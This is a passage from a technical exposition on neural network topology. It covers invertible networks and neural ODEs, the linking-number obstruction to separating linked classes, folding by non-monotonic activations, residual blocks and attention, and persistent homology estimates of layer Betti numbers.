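The theorem shows that topology never forces a network to merge distinct points if the network can use one more dimension. It gives no reason to expect training to find such a solution. The function ψ is already a perfect classifier, so a network that computes it has separated the classes before the linear layer.

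### Whether the constructed networks are one-to-one

Yang and colleagues extend the result to networks. For any disjoint compact classes in n dimensions, some network with n + 1 neurons per layer makes them linearly separable. The activation can be leaky ReLU, ELU or SELU. The last two curve towards a fixed negative value as the input decreases, while leaky ReLU continues in a straight line. The proof uses the fact that such networks can approximate any smooth invertible map of the space arbitrarily closely.

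A network that closely approximates a one-to-one function need not be one-to-one itself. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 can stay close to x and still be constant on a short stretch. Yang and colleagues do not address this, but a small change to the weights fixes it. All three activations are one-to-one, so only a weight matrix can send two different points to the same point. If every hidden layer has exactly n + 1 neurons, with idle ones added where necessary, a slight change to the weights can always give every matrix full rank while moving the outputs on the classes arbitrarily little. The classes were some positive distance from the separating hyperplane, so they stay separated. The resulting network is one-to-one and preserves every Betti number of every class.

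The example networks in the paper are not one-to-one on the whole space. The first uses three neurons per layer to separate two discs from a ring around them, but one of its matrices has a row of zeros and its output is two-dimensional. It maps the plane to the plane and separates a disc from a surrounding ring, so by the argument above it sends some different points to the same point. The second maps two interlocked rings from three dimensions into a plane, so it must also merge points of the space. It need not merge any of the data, though. Yang and colleagues describe its output as two separate circles, in which case each ring keeps its loop.

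The paper also proves that networks can separate some classes without adding a dimension. For data in n dimensions, where n is at least 2, n neurons per layer are enough if disjoint balls, which may be bent and stretched, cover the data and each ball contains points of only one class. For n = 3, this answers a question in Olah's essay by showing that, with these activations, three neurons per layer are enough to separate any classes that a deformation of three-dimensional space can pull apart.

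The disc and the ring fail this condition only narrowly. Cutting a thin wedge out of the ring leaves a C shape, which a bent disc can cover without touching the inner class. A network with two neurons per layer can therefore classify every point outside the wedge correctly, however thin the wedge is. Olah's two-neuron network got stuck at 80% accuracy in training, but the topological obstacle rules out only perfect accuracy. This matters for real data because classifiers usually make some errors on it anyway.

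### Neural ODEs

Each layer of a residual network, or ResNet, adds a correction f(x) to its input x. A *neural ODE* is the limit of infinitely many infinitely small corrections. Each point moves along a path with velocity dx/dt = f(x, t), where f is a neural network, and its position at a fixed final time is the output. If f is smooth enough, two different paths are never at the same position at the same time. The map from starting positions to final positions is therefore one-to-one, and running time backwards gives its inverse, so every such neural ODE is a homeomorphism, whatever its weights.

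Trajectories of a neural ODE cannot cross, and Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) proved in *Augmented Neural ODEs* that neural ODEs therefore cannot represent some functions. *Equivariant Manifold Neural ODEs and Differential Invariants* (2024) gives the map from x to −x as the standard example. On a line, the points 1 and −1 would have to swap places, so their trajectories would cross. The example works only in odd dimensions. In the plane, for instance, a half-turn sends every x to −x.

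A neural ODE in the plane cannot separate the disc from the ring either, by the same proof as for tanh layers. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) shows more generally that a neural ODE between linear layers can't represent any function with a critical point, such as a minimum, if the weight matrices have full rank and no dimensions are added. A score that is negative on the disc and positive all around it has a minimum inside, so such a network can't represent it.

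Dupont and colleagues addressed this by adding extra coordinates to the input, all starting at zero. On the line, a second coordinate makes room for the half-turn, which carries (x, 0) to (−x, 0) without collisions. For the disc and the ring, one can hold x fixed and move the new coordinate z with velocity ψ(x). After one unit of time the point reaches (x, ψ(x)), which is the embedding of Yang and colleagues. Dupont and colleagues found that augmented models learned simpler flows than plain ones, and so were more stable, generalised better and needed less computation.

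A flow preserves the topology of its input even in a larger space, so the ring keeps its hole throughout. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) mentions this limit only for flows that stay in the same space, and uses it to explain the need for extra coordinates.

A network can keep distinct points separate until its final linear layer, which can then map them to the same output. Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (2019) that a neural ODE in 2p dimensions can approximate any homeomorphism of p-dimensional space, and that adding a single linear layer on top makes the model a universal approximator of continuous functions, including those that are not one-to-one.

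### Invertible image classifiers

These constructions show what is possible with hand-picked functions. Whether a network that cannot glue would also learn to classify photographs was a separate question, which Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, set out to answer. They built a deep convolutional network that is invertible up to its final classification step. Each block splits its input into two halves, x and y, and computes

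(x, y) → (y, x + F(y)).

We can recover the input from the output (u, v) as y = u and x = v − F(u). This requires subtracting F(u), not inverting F, so F can be any network, including one with ReLUs. The block is still a homeomorphism.

Jacobsen and colleagues built on the RevNet, a partly invertible design. They trained two versions of their own network on ImageNet and compared them with a ResNet and a RevNet.

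| Network | One-to-one before the final step | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 50 layers | No guarantee | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | No guarantee | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet with added dimensions | Yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet with constant dimension | Yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

The version that adds dimensions by padding the image with channels of zeros matched the ResNet but needed about seven times as many parameters. The version that keeps the dimension constant had about as many parameters as the ResNet and was two percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues thought further engineering could narrow the gap, since they had tried few settings. They could reconstruct the input images from the output of the last invertible layer with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

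The result is weaker because the i-RevNet averages its invertible features over all positions in the image and applies a ReLU, which may glue points, before the linear layer. But Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a separate linear classifier on the averaged features for 100 of the ImageNet classes, and it did slightly better than the network's own 77% accuracy on those classes. Averaging is linear, so this was in effect a linear classifier acting on a one-to-one image of the data. The classifier's accuracy rose with depth, as it did in the ResNet.

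The invertible network also contracted the data strongly. For a typical image, Jacobsen and colleagues computed how much the network stretches or shrinks small changes to the input in each of 150,528 directions. The 1,000 most stretched directions accounted for 80% of the sum of the squared stretching factors. Most small changes to an image therefore nearly vanish by the last layer, but none vanish completely. A network can discard almost all variation in practice without changing any Betti number.

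*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) made an ordinary ResNet invertible with fewer changes. It limited the correction g in each block x + g(x) so that g always changes by less than its input does. If two different inputs x and y gave the same output, then x − y would equal g(y) − g(x), which is impossible because g(y) and g(x) are closer together than x and y are. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the invertible network had an error of 6.78%, compared with 6.69% for the same network without the limit and 5.50% for a standard 164-layer ResNet. The input again included extra channels of zeros. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) describes a 110-layer invertible network for CIFAR-10 whose last invertible stage feeds directly into a linear layer.

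These networks date from 2018 and 2019, and their error rates are no longer close to the best, so the relevant comparison is with similar ordinary networks of the time. On these datasets, networks guaranteed not to glue points together were between zero and about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones. In the best case, matching the ordinary network's accuracy took extra parameters.

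An ordinary network isn't guaranteed to be one-to-one, but it may be. Behrmann and colleagues tested this by trying to reconstruct images from the outputs of their unconstrained ResNets. They succeeded after training on MNIST but failed after training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and concluded that it is hard to predict which networks will be invertible. The CIFAR failures are weaker evidence than the MNIST success, because the reconstruction method can fail even when an inverse exists. Even if a network maps two points in pixel space to the same output, they may not be images of the same class, and the Betti numbers may not fall. Whether trained networks simplify the topology of their classes, as Naitzat and colleagues claim, therefore remains a question for experiment. In networks too narrow to add a dimension, folding may be the only way to separate some classes.

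## Linked classes and the need to fold space

The previous section showed that a network with one spare dimension can always separate its classes without gluing points together. Without the spare dimension, most plain networks, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, cannot separate some classes. One example is the pair of interlocked rings from earlier sections, where ring X consists of the points (cos t, sin t, 0) and ring Y of the points (1 + cos s, 0, sin s), with t and s running from 0 to 2π. Ren and Lim proved that no plain network with three neurons per layer and an activation such as ReLU or tanh can separate the rings, however deep it is. They then worked out which kinds of network can, and found that the deciding factor is the ability to fold space.

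### The linking number

The proof tracks the linking number of the two rings through the layers. To calculate it, we choose a direction along each curve and draw the pair on a flat page as seen from some viewpoint. Each place where one curve passes in front of the other counts as +1 if turning the front curve's direction anticlockwise by less than 180 degrees gives the rear curve's direction, and as −1 if the turn is clockwise. The linking number is half the sum of these values.

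Y looks like a line segment when viewed straight down the third axis. In a tilted view that draws each point (x, y, z) at (x, y + z/2), X appears as a circle of radius 1 and Y as an ellipse centered at (1, 0), two units wide and one unit high. The two curves cross at about (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50).

At the upper crossing, Y is in front and heads left while X heads up and to the left, so the turn from Y to X is clockwise and the sign is −1. At the lower crossing, X is in front and heads up and to the right while Y heads right, so the turn from X to Y is also clockwise and the sign is again −1. The linking number is therefore −1. Reversing the direction of one ring would make it 1.

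Gauss found an equivalent formula that needs no drawing:

link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮ ∮ (x − y)·(dx × dy) / |x − y|³,

where x runs along X and y along Y. For each pair of points, the direction from y to x is a point on the unit sphere. As x and y take small steps dx and dy, this direction sweeps out a small patch of the sphere, and the integrand is the patch's signed area. The whole sphere has area 4π, so the integral counts how many times, on balance, the directions cover it. The pairs whose direction points straight at the viewer are the crossings with X in front, which is why the two definitions agree.

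The integral cannot jump as the curves move continuously, as long as they do not touch each other. Its value is always a whole number, so it could change only by jumping. The linking number therefore stays the same under any deformation in which the two curves never meet, even if one of them passes through itself.

It follows that linearly separable curves have linking number 0. We can shrink each curve in straight lines to a point on its own side of the separating plane, and the two never meet. At the end, the direction between the two points is constant and covers no area on the sphere, so the linking number is 0. It must also have been 0 at the start, because it cannot change while the curves stay apart.

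### Why a plain network cannot unlink the rings

A classifier thus has to change the linking number of the rings from −1 to 0 before its last layer. Suppose that a plain network with three neurons per layer does so. The images of the two rings cannot meet at any layer, because no later layer could separate two points that coincide. The linking number is therefore defined at every layer, even where a ring's image crosses or retraces itself. Ren and Lim go through the steps such a network can take.

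An affine map with an invertible matrix preserves the linking number up to sign. If the determinant is positive, a path of invertible matrices connects the identity to the matrix, as in the previous section, and no two points meet along that path. If the determinant is negative, the map also includes a reflection, which reverses the sign of every crossing.

An activation needs a separate argument, because ReLU is not one-to-one. Ren and Lim call an activation *monotonic* if it never falls as its input increases, or never rises. ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are all monotonic. For an activation σ that never falls, move every point of both rings along the straight line

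(1 − u)x + uσ(x), with u running from 0 to 1.

Any point x of X and any point y of Y differ in some coordinate, say xᵢ < yᵢ, and then σ(xᵢ) ≤ σ(yᵢ). For every u below 1, the i-th coordinate of the point that started at x is therefore strictly smaller than that of the point that started at y. The two points can meet only at u = 1, and the assumption that the images stay disjoint rules this out, so the linking number does not change. An activation that never rises is the mirror image of one that never falls, and the mirroring again affects only the sign.

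ReLU can therefore destroy a hole but cannot undo a link. It can shrink a ring to a point by setting all its coordinates to 0, but if another ring passes through the first, the two must touch as the first shrinks.

Yang (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks based on topological degree theory*, reached a similar result earlier, using a different deformation. Each coordinate moves with velocity ReLU(x) − x, so positive coordinates stay where they are and negative ones decay towards 0. This flow is one-to-one at any finite time and converges to ReLU as time goes to infinity.

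That leaves affine maps with a singular matrix W. Some nonzero vector v then has Wv = 0, so sliding Y in the direction v does not change Y's image. Suppose the images of X and Y are disjoint. Then Y never hits X as it slides, since a point of Y that reached a point of X would share its image. The linking number therefore stays at −1. But once Y has slid far enough, a plane separates it from X, so the linking number must be 0, which is a contradiction. A singular map therefore always makes the images of linked rings intersect. For example, dropping the third coordinate turns Y into the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which intersects the circle X at (1, 0).

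The linking number is thus 1 or −1 at every layer of the network, and the rings are never linearly separable.

### The scope of the theorem

The theorem holds in any dimension d if the rings are replaced by closed manifolds (manifolds without edges) of dimensions m and n, where m + n = d − 1. The linking number is the number of times that the directions from points on one manifold to points on the other cover the unit sphere in d dimensions. If it is not 0, no plain network with continuous, monotonic activations and at most d neurons per layer can make the manifolds linearly separable. In a convolutional network, the limit of d applies to the total number of values in a layer.

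A point and a circle around it are linked in the plane, since their dimensions, 0 and 1, add up to one less than the plane's. The theorem therefore covers the disc and the ring, and extends the previous section's two-neuron limit from one-to-one activations to ReLU. For every d ≥ 2, plain networks of width d likewise cannot separate a d-dimensional ball from a shell around it.

Yang derived a limit on approximation from this case. If the network has a single output and no layer wider than d, some point of the sphere gets the same output as the centre. A function that is 0 at the centre and 1 on the sphere therefore differs from the network's output by at least 1/2 somewhere. Ren and Lim also conclude that networks with monotonic activations need at least d + 1 neurons per layer to approximate every continuous function of d inputs. They present only the proof as new, since Hanin and Sellke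 proved the bound for ReLU in 2017.

Two curves with linking number 0 can still be linked. The two loops of the Whitehead link, for example, have linking number 0 but cannot be separated without cutting one. The theorem does not apply to them, and Ren and Lim leave finer measures of linking to a companion paper.

The condition on dimensions matters more for photographs. Two classes can be linked in this sense only if they contain closed manifolds whose dimensions add up to d − 1. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension was 43. Two classes of that dimension could be linked in a space of at most 87 dimensions, whereas ImageNet images have 150,528 pixel values. If such estimates are even roughly right, the obstacle can arise only where a network compresses its data into a narrow layer.

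### Unlinking the rings by folding

The proof fails for the absolute value because it is not monotonic. On the straight path from t to |t|, a point that starts at −1 passes through 0.5 on its way to 1, while a point at 0.5 does not move. The classes can therefore pass through each other during the deformation even though they are disjoint before and after.

Ren and Lim give a sequence of absolute values and affine maps that separates the rings in three dimensions. In the coordinates used here, it has three steps:

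1. Replace the first coordinate x by |x|. X becomes the half-circle of points (|cos t|, sin t, 0). Y does not change, because its first coordinate is never negative.
2. Replace x by 1 − x. X becomes (1 − |cos t|, sin t, 0) and Y becomes (−cos s, 0, sin s).
3. Take the absolute value of every coordinate. X becomes (1 − |cos t|, |sin t|, 0) and Y becomes (|cos s|, 0, |sin s|).

The plane x − y + z = 1/2 now separates the rings. The left-hand side is 1 − |cos t| − |sin t| on X, which is at most 0, and |cos s| + |sin s| on Y, which is at least 1.

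The linking number already becomes 0 at step 1. X then travels out along the half-circle and back the same way, so it can shrink to a point along its own path without touching Y. But no plane separates the curves yet, because the origin lies on Y and is halfway between the half-circle's two ends.

This construction glues opposite points of X together and so removes its loop. Folding at x = −0.1 instead of x = 0, so that x becomes |x + 0.1| − 0.1, avoids this gluing. The left part of the circle lands just inside the right part, and X becomes a thin crescent-shaped loop that doesn't touch itself and that Y no longer passes through. No two data points merge, and both rings still have β1 = 1. The crescent can then shrink and move away from Y without further folding. A network of this width must fold the space around the data, but it can do so without changing any Betti number of the classes.

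### Which networks can fold

GELU is not monotonic, so a plain GELU network can fold. Its graph is close to a parabola near its minimum at t ≈ −0.75, and an affine map can shift and shrink the data into that region. Two GELU neurons can then compute approximately x² and y², up to scaling and a constant. The sum x² + y² is the height that separated the disc from the ring in the earlier lift, so one layer of two GELU neurons followed by a linear layer separates the two classes. Swish, which is t divided by 1 + exp(−t), has a minimum near −1.3 and can fold in the same way.

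Residual networks can fold even with ReLU, because

|x| = x + 2ReLU(−x).

The skip connection supplies x and the layer supplies the correction 2ReLU(−x). More generally, x + c·ReLU(−x) equals (1 − c)x for negative x. This function is one-to-one if c is less than 1, equals ReLU(x) if c = 1, and folds if c is greater than 1. The invertible residual networks of the previous section limit corrections in a way that amounts to c < 1, so they cannot fold. A neural ODE, whose steps are infinitely small, cannot fold either.

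A residual block with two neurons can map (x, y) to (|x|, |y|), the fold that earlier separated the disc from the ring. The claim in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* that this task needs a layer with at least three hidden units, whatever the depth, therefore depends on the kind of layer. Ren and Lim also trained a residual network with three blocks of width 2 on 50,000 points from each class to check whether training finds the fold. The first block learned a correction close to 2ReLU(−x), and its output put the disc and the ring on opposite sides of a line. Several runs with different random starting weights produced similar folds.

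Attention, the main operation in transformers, can fold approximately. A transformer processes a sequence of items called tokens, and attention outputs weighted averages of values computed from the tokens, with weights that themselves depend on the tokens. Ren and Lim enter the same coordinate x as two tokens, adding 1 to the second to mark its position. With the weights they choose, the output for the second token simplifies to

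x + 1 − S(25x + 3.5), where S(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

This function falls between x ≈ −0.27 and x ≈ −0.01 and rises after that, so it has the V shape of |x| with a rounded bottom. Below −0.27 it also rises as x increases, so the data must first be scaled to fit the V. The construction uses a transformer without residual connections, so the fold comes from attention alone.

Adding one neuron per layer also removes the obstacle for ReLU networks, as it does for the leaky ReLU networks in the previous section. ReLU networks of width d + 1 can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, so one of them outputs values near 1 on the first class, near 2 on the second, and so on.

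Ren and Lim summarise what networks of width d can do to data in d dimensions. In the table, "yes" means that some choice of weights achieves the result.

| Network of width d | Join separate pieces | Fill holes | Unlink two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible network or neural ODE | No | No | No |
| Plain, monotonic activation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autoencoder with monotonic activations and a d-dimensional bottleneck | Yes | Yes | No |
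| Plain, nonmonotonic activation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residual network with ReLU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, the bottleneck, and reconstructs the input from them.

The comparison depends on how one counts width. A plain ReLU layer needs two neurons per coordinate to compute |x|, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A residual block needs only one because the skip connection carries a second copy of x past the layer, and the attention construction stores x in two tokens. Both could be counted as wider than their nominal width.

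### Experiments on linked rings and spheres

To test the theory, Ren and Lim thickened the two rings slightly and sampled 3,000 points from each. They trained networks with three neurons per layer on 80% of the points and measured accuracy on the rest, where guessing would give 50%. They compared ReLU with GELU at 12 depths from 3 to 20 layers, training 30 networks with different random seeds for each activation function at each depth, for a total of 720.

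| Layers | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, mean accuracy (%) | 84.3 | 77.1 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 50.3 |
| ReLU, best run (%) | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 54.4 |
| GELU, mean accuracy (%) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 72.8 | 52.8 |
| GELU, best run (%) | 92.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.6 | 90.1 |

No ReLU network exceeded 92.8% accuracy, while the best GELU networks with 5 to 12 layers classified every held-out point correctly. But the average GELU network did no better than the best ReLU networks, so most GELU runs did not find a full solution. Residual networks with ReLU were more reliable. In a separate comparison at depths of 3 to 8 layers, Ren and Lim found that these networks averaged between 96.6% and 98.5%, and at every depth the best of 30 runs reached 100%. Plain ReLU networks averaged between 64.8% and 83.9%, with a best run of 92.3%.

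The theorem rules out perfect accuracy but does not explain why ReLU networks stopped near 93%. Cutting a thin slice out of one ring unlinks the pair, so some leaky ReLU network with three neurons per layer classifies every point outside the slice correctly, as with the wedge in the previous section. The 93% limit therefore partly reflects which solutions training finds. Training also explains why the accuracy of ReLU networks falls steeply with depth, as Ren and Lim acknowledge.

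Ren and Lim tested the theory more directly, and their results support it. They measured the smallest distance between the images of two linked rings after each layer of the best five-layer network of each type. The rings started 0.83 apart. In the ReLU network, the distance fell to 0.06 after the first layer and 0.00 after the second, so the classes had collided, as the theorem requires of any network that cannot unlink them. In the GELU network, the linking number was 0 after the first layer, when the rings were still 0.11 apart, and the distance then grew to 1.41. The residual network also unlinked the rings immediately, and they ended 3.73 apart.

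Two ordinary spheres can be linked in five dimensions, since 2 + 2 = 5 − 1, with neither inside the other. Ren and Lim trained networks with five layers of five neurons to tell such spheres apart, using up to 50 linked pairs placed far from one another. The table gives the best accuracy from 100 runs.

| Number of linked pairs | ReLU (%) | ReLU with skip connections (%) | GELU (%) | Swish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
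| 1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| 20 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| 50 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |

With a single pair, plain ReLU networks did almost as well as the others. Ren and Lim explain that a network that cannot unlink the classes only has to make errors in a small region near the link, and that this region is a smaller share of the data in higher dimensions. With ten or more pairs, the best nonmonotonic network was about four points ahead of the best monotonic one. Networks with skip connections, which can fold space according to the theory, had no consistent advantage in these tests and did worse than plain ReLU networks with 10 and 20 pairs. Five layers may be too few for so many links.

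Accuracy improved with wider layers, but more slowly than the theory might suggest. On ten linked pairs of three-dimensional spheres in seven dimensions, ReLU networks with 7 neurons per layer averaged 87.9%. Eight neurons per layer are enough in principle, but networks of that width averaged 86.7%. The average rose to 95.4% with 14 neurons and 99.6% with 35. The theorem about width d + 1 does not limit depth, and these networks had only five layers.

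### Are classes of photographs linked?

Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values each. They enlarged the dataset to about a million images by flipping, cropping and recolouring the originals. They then reduced every image to three numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Within each class, they connected neighbouring points into a graph and listed the graph's loops. They then used the Gauss integral to calculate the linking numbers between loops of different classes. A loop of 58 bird images and a loop of 40 deer images, for example, had linking number −1.

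They repeated the search 11 times for each of the 45 pairs of classes, with freshly altered images each time. They counted 27 pairs as strongly linked, meaning at least 70% of the searches found a link. Eight pairs were weakly linked or unlinked, with links in at most 30% of the searches, and ten were in between. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of the searches, and frogs and ships in 18%.

If links make classification harder for monotonic networks, nonmonotonic ones should have an advantage on the linked pairs. Ren and Lim trained eight-layer convolutional networks without skip connections and with at most 3,072 values in any layer. On deer and dogs, the three nonmonotonic activations scored between 90.1% and 90.8%, and the four monotonic ones between 87.4% and 89.6%. The best nonmonotonic activation beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 points. On frogs and ships, the gap was 0.1 points. The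 gap also disappeared for deer and dogs when the networks had skip connections, as the theory predicts.

The 1.2-point gap is small. Each pair has 2,000 test images, so the gap is 24 images, and an accuracy near 90% on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Ren and Lim give one accuracy per activation and don't report the variation between training runs. If the ranking of the seven activations were random, the three nonmonotonic ones would take the top three places one time in 35. Frogs and ships are also an easy pair, with accuracies of about 97% to 98%, which leaves little room for improvement.

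For birds and deer, GELU beat ReLU by 6.5 points on test images near the detected loops, compared with 1.6 points on all test images. But only 31 test images were near the loops, so the 6.5-point gap is about two images.

Networks also confused strongly linked pairs most often. ReLU networks confused them at a rate of 6.4%, compared with 2.1% for weakly linked pairs, and the GELU rates were almost the same, at 6.0% and 1.8%. If links were hard because monotonic networks cannot undo them, GELU networks should have been less affected. Similar appearance is a simpler explanation, since deer look more like dogs than frogs look like ships. Ren and Lim found that linking predicted confusion somewhat better than the average pixel-space distance between classes did, with rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.41, but they accept that they cannot fully separate topology from resemblance.

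Ren and Lim describe the CIFAR-10 evidence as correlational, and warn that the reduction to three dimensions may create some links and hide others. Two loops can never be linked in 3,072 dimensions, because their dimensions add up to 2, far short of the 3,071 needed for linking. Any link between loops in the three-dimensional picture is therefore a product of the projection. They also tried 20 random projections to three dimensions, which gave links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs of classes, compared with 21 for PCA in the same test. Even frogs and ships were linked in 11 of the 20. Links in the full pixel space would have to involve manifolds of much higher dimension, and the search was not designed to find them.

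## How the topology of a layer is estimated from data points

The theorems about linking and folding concern whole manifolds, but an experimenter has only a finite set of activations, one point for each input to the network. On their own, 1,000 points are 1,000 separate pieces with no holes. Persistent homology estimates the Betti numbers of the class manifold the points were sampled from by joining nearby points and gradually increasing the joining distance.

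### From points to a barcode

The method needs only the distance between each pair of points. At a chosen scale ε, the *Vietoris–Rips complex* contains an edge between any two points at most ε apart, a filled triangle for any three points with edges between all of them, a solid tetrahedron for any four such points, and so on in higher dimensions. (Naitzat and colleagues write 2ε in the definition instead of ε, which halves every scale.)

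The Betti numbers of the complex come from linear algebra. Let n₀ be the number of points, n₁ the number of edges, n₂ the number of triangles, and so on. The boundary matrix ∂ₖ has one column for each k-dimensional block, with a 1 for every block of one dimension lower on its boundary and 0 elsewhere. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0,

βₖ = nₖ − rank ∂ₖ − rank ∂ₖ₊₁, with rank ∂₀ = 0.

The first two terms count the independent closed cycles, and the third removes those that the complex has filled in.

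The four corners of a unit square are an example small enough to work out by hand. The sides have length 1 and the diagonals have length √2 ≈ 1.414.

- Below ε = 1 there are no edges, so β0 = 4.
- From ε = 1 up to 1.414, the complex has the four sides and no triangles. The rank of ∂₁ is 3, so β0 = 4 − 3 = 1 and β1 = 4 − 3 = 1. The four pieces have become one loop.
- At ε = 1.414 the diagonals appear, which makes six edges, four triangles and one tetrahedron. The ranks of ∂₁, ∂₂ and ∂₃ are 3, 3 and 1, so β1 = 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 and β2 = 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. Nothing changes at larger scales.

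Each complex contains all the complexes at smaller scales, so one can follow a feature as ε grows. A loop is *born* at the scale where it first appears and *dies* when triangles fill it. When two pieces merge, one of them dies. The *barcode* has one bar per feature, running from birth to death. The square has four bars for its pieces, all starting at 0. Three end at 1 and the fourth never ends. The square also has one bar for its loop, from 1 to 1.414.

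One reason to trust long bars is that small errors in the data cannot create or destroy them. If every point moves by at most δ, no distance changes by more than 2δ, and neither end of a bar moves by more than 2δ. Naitzat and colleagues also cite a theorem by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger. Under this theorem, the union of balls of radius ε around the sample points has the same Betti numbers as the manifold if the sample is dense enough and ε is small compared with the radius of the manifold's sharpest bend and the gap between parts of it that come close to each other.

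### Squeezing the square

Suppose a layer multiplies the second coordinate by 0.2. This map is linear and invertible, so it is a homeomorphism. If the four points came from the outline of the square, the outline still has one piece and one loop after the map. The corners now form a 1 by 0.2 rectangle with diagonals of length √1.04 ≈ 1.020.

| Shape | Four pieces | Two pieces | One piece with a loop | One piece, no loop |
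|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | ε below 1 | Never | 1 to 1.414 | From 1.414 |
| Rectangle, 1 by 0.2 | ε below 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 1 to 1.020 | From 1.020 |

The loop's lifetime falls from 0.414 to 0.020, although the topology of the underlying shape has not changed. Someone counting loops at ε = 1.2 would find one before the layer and none after it, and might conclude that the layer had removed a hole. This is the main risk in comparing layers, because trained layers stretch some directions far more than others.

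A larger sample reduces the error but does not remove it. Forty points evenly spaced around the square's outline give a loop that lasts from 0.1 to 1 before the squeeze, but only from 0.1 to about 0.22 after it. The theorem of Niyogi and colleagues does not guarantee a correct estimate here, because the squeeze has brought opposite sides of the outline closer together. A sample that was dense enough at the input can therefore be too sparse for a later layer.

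The estimate can also show a loop that does not exist. An arc whose ends almost meet has no loop, but a long loop bar appears once ε exceeds the gap. Beshkov found a false loop of this kind in a curve that a network had learned to draw, and proposes quotient homology as an alternative that does not require a distance. A finite sample of activations cannot show whether a layer has glued two parts of a class together or only brought them very close.

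### Persistence landscapes

Barcodes are awkward to average over many networks. *Statistical topological data analysis using persistence landscapes* (2012) introduced a summary that is easier to handle. It replaces a bar from a to b with the tent-shaped function

f(t) = max(0, min(t − a, b − t)),

which rises from 0 at a to a height of (b − a)/2 halfway along the bar and falls back to 0 at b. At each scale t, λ₁(t) is the height of the tallest tent, λ₂(t) the height of the second tallest, and so on. The sequence λ₁, λ₂, … is the *persistence landscape*. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) notes that no information is lost in going from the barcode to the landscape.

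Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, averaged landscapes over many trained networks. They use the term "topological complexity" for the norm of a layer's landscape instead of the sum of its Betti numbers:

‖λ‖² = Σₖ ∫ λₖ(t)² dt.

Sorting the tents by height does not change the sum of their squares, so each bar of length L adds L³/12 to ‖λ‖². One bar of length 1 therefore adds as much as a thousand bars of length 0.1. The loop of the unit square has a norm of 0.077, almost a hundred times the norm of 0.0008 for the loop of the squeezed square.

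Cubing the bar lengths before adding them keeps short noise bars from dominating the total. *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (2025) reports that the sum of uncubed lengths was higher for a three-dimensional Gaussian blob with hundreds of tiny loops than for a clean circle with one long loop.

### Choices that decide the result

Naitzat and colleagues link each point to its k nearest neighbours and define the distance between two points as the smallest number of links between them. With k = 2, the corners of a unit square form a ring of four links. The corners of a rectangle do too, however thin it is, because the diagonal is always longer than either side. In both cases the loop appears at distance 1 and is filled in at distance 2, so squeezing the square into a thin rectangle doesn't affect how long the loop lasts.

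But the result depends on k. With k = 3, every corner links to every other and the loop never appears. With k = 1, the corners form two pairs that never join. Larger samples can also be linked wrongly. If a layer squeezes the forty-point outline to a width of 0.05, most points on the long sides are closer to the point opposite than to the next point along the side, so links cut across the shape.

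Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, chose k by testing it on data with known topology. One of their classes consisted of nine separate discs. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew a random quarter of the points and raised k until the graph had nine connected components (β0 = 9). The most common result was k = 14, which they used for every layer. This procedure does not work for photographs, because their Betti numbers are unknown, and a k that suits the input may not suit a later layer.

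The distance between points can also be measured by cosine distance, which compares only their directions from the origin. *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) reports results for measurements of 86 fossil teeth. Straight-line distance gives mostly short loop bars, but cosine distance gives one loop that lasts from 0.15 to 0.79. Points that fill a disc around the origin also give a loop under cosine distance, because their directions cover a full circle, so the long bar does not prove that the data themselves form a ring.

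Betti numbers are quick to compute at a single scale, but the result can depend almost entirely on the scale chosen. For images of the digit 0 from MNIST, before they passed through any layer, Naitzat and colleagues found a topological complexity of 525 at scale 1.5, 6 at scale 2.5 and 1 at scale 3.5. Shaw and colleagues considered scales from 0.1 to 0.9 for MNIST and concentrated on 0.2 and 0.3, because smaller scales left the points in disconnected pieces and larger ones quickly joined them all. Focusing on two scales is a sensible way to look for a trend, but it gives only weak evidence that the trend holds at other scales.

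Computing a full barcode for every layer avoids the choice of scale, but the computing time rises steeply with the number of points. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) report in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* that it grows like n to the power 3(δ + 1) for n points and holes of dimension δ. At that rate, doubling the number of points makes the calculation 64 times longer for loops (δ = 1) and 512 times longer for voids (δ = 2).

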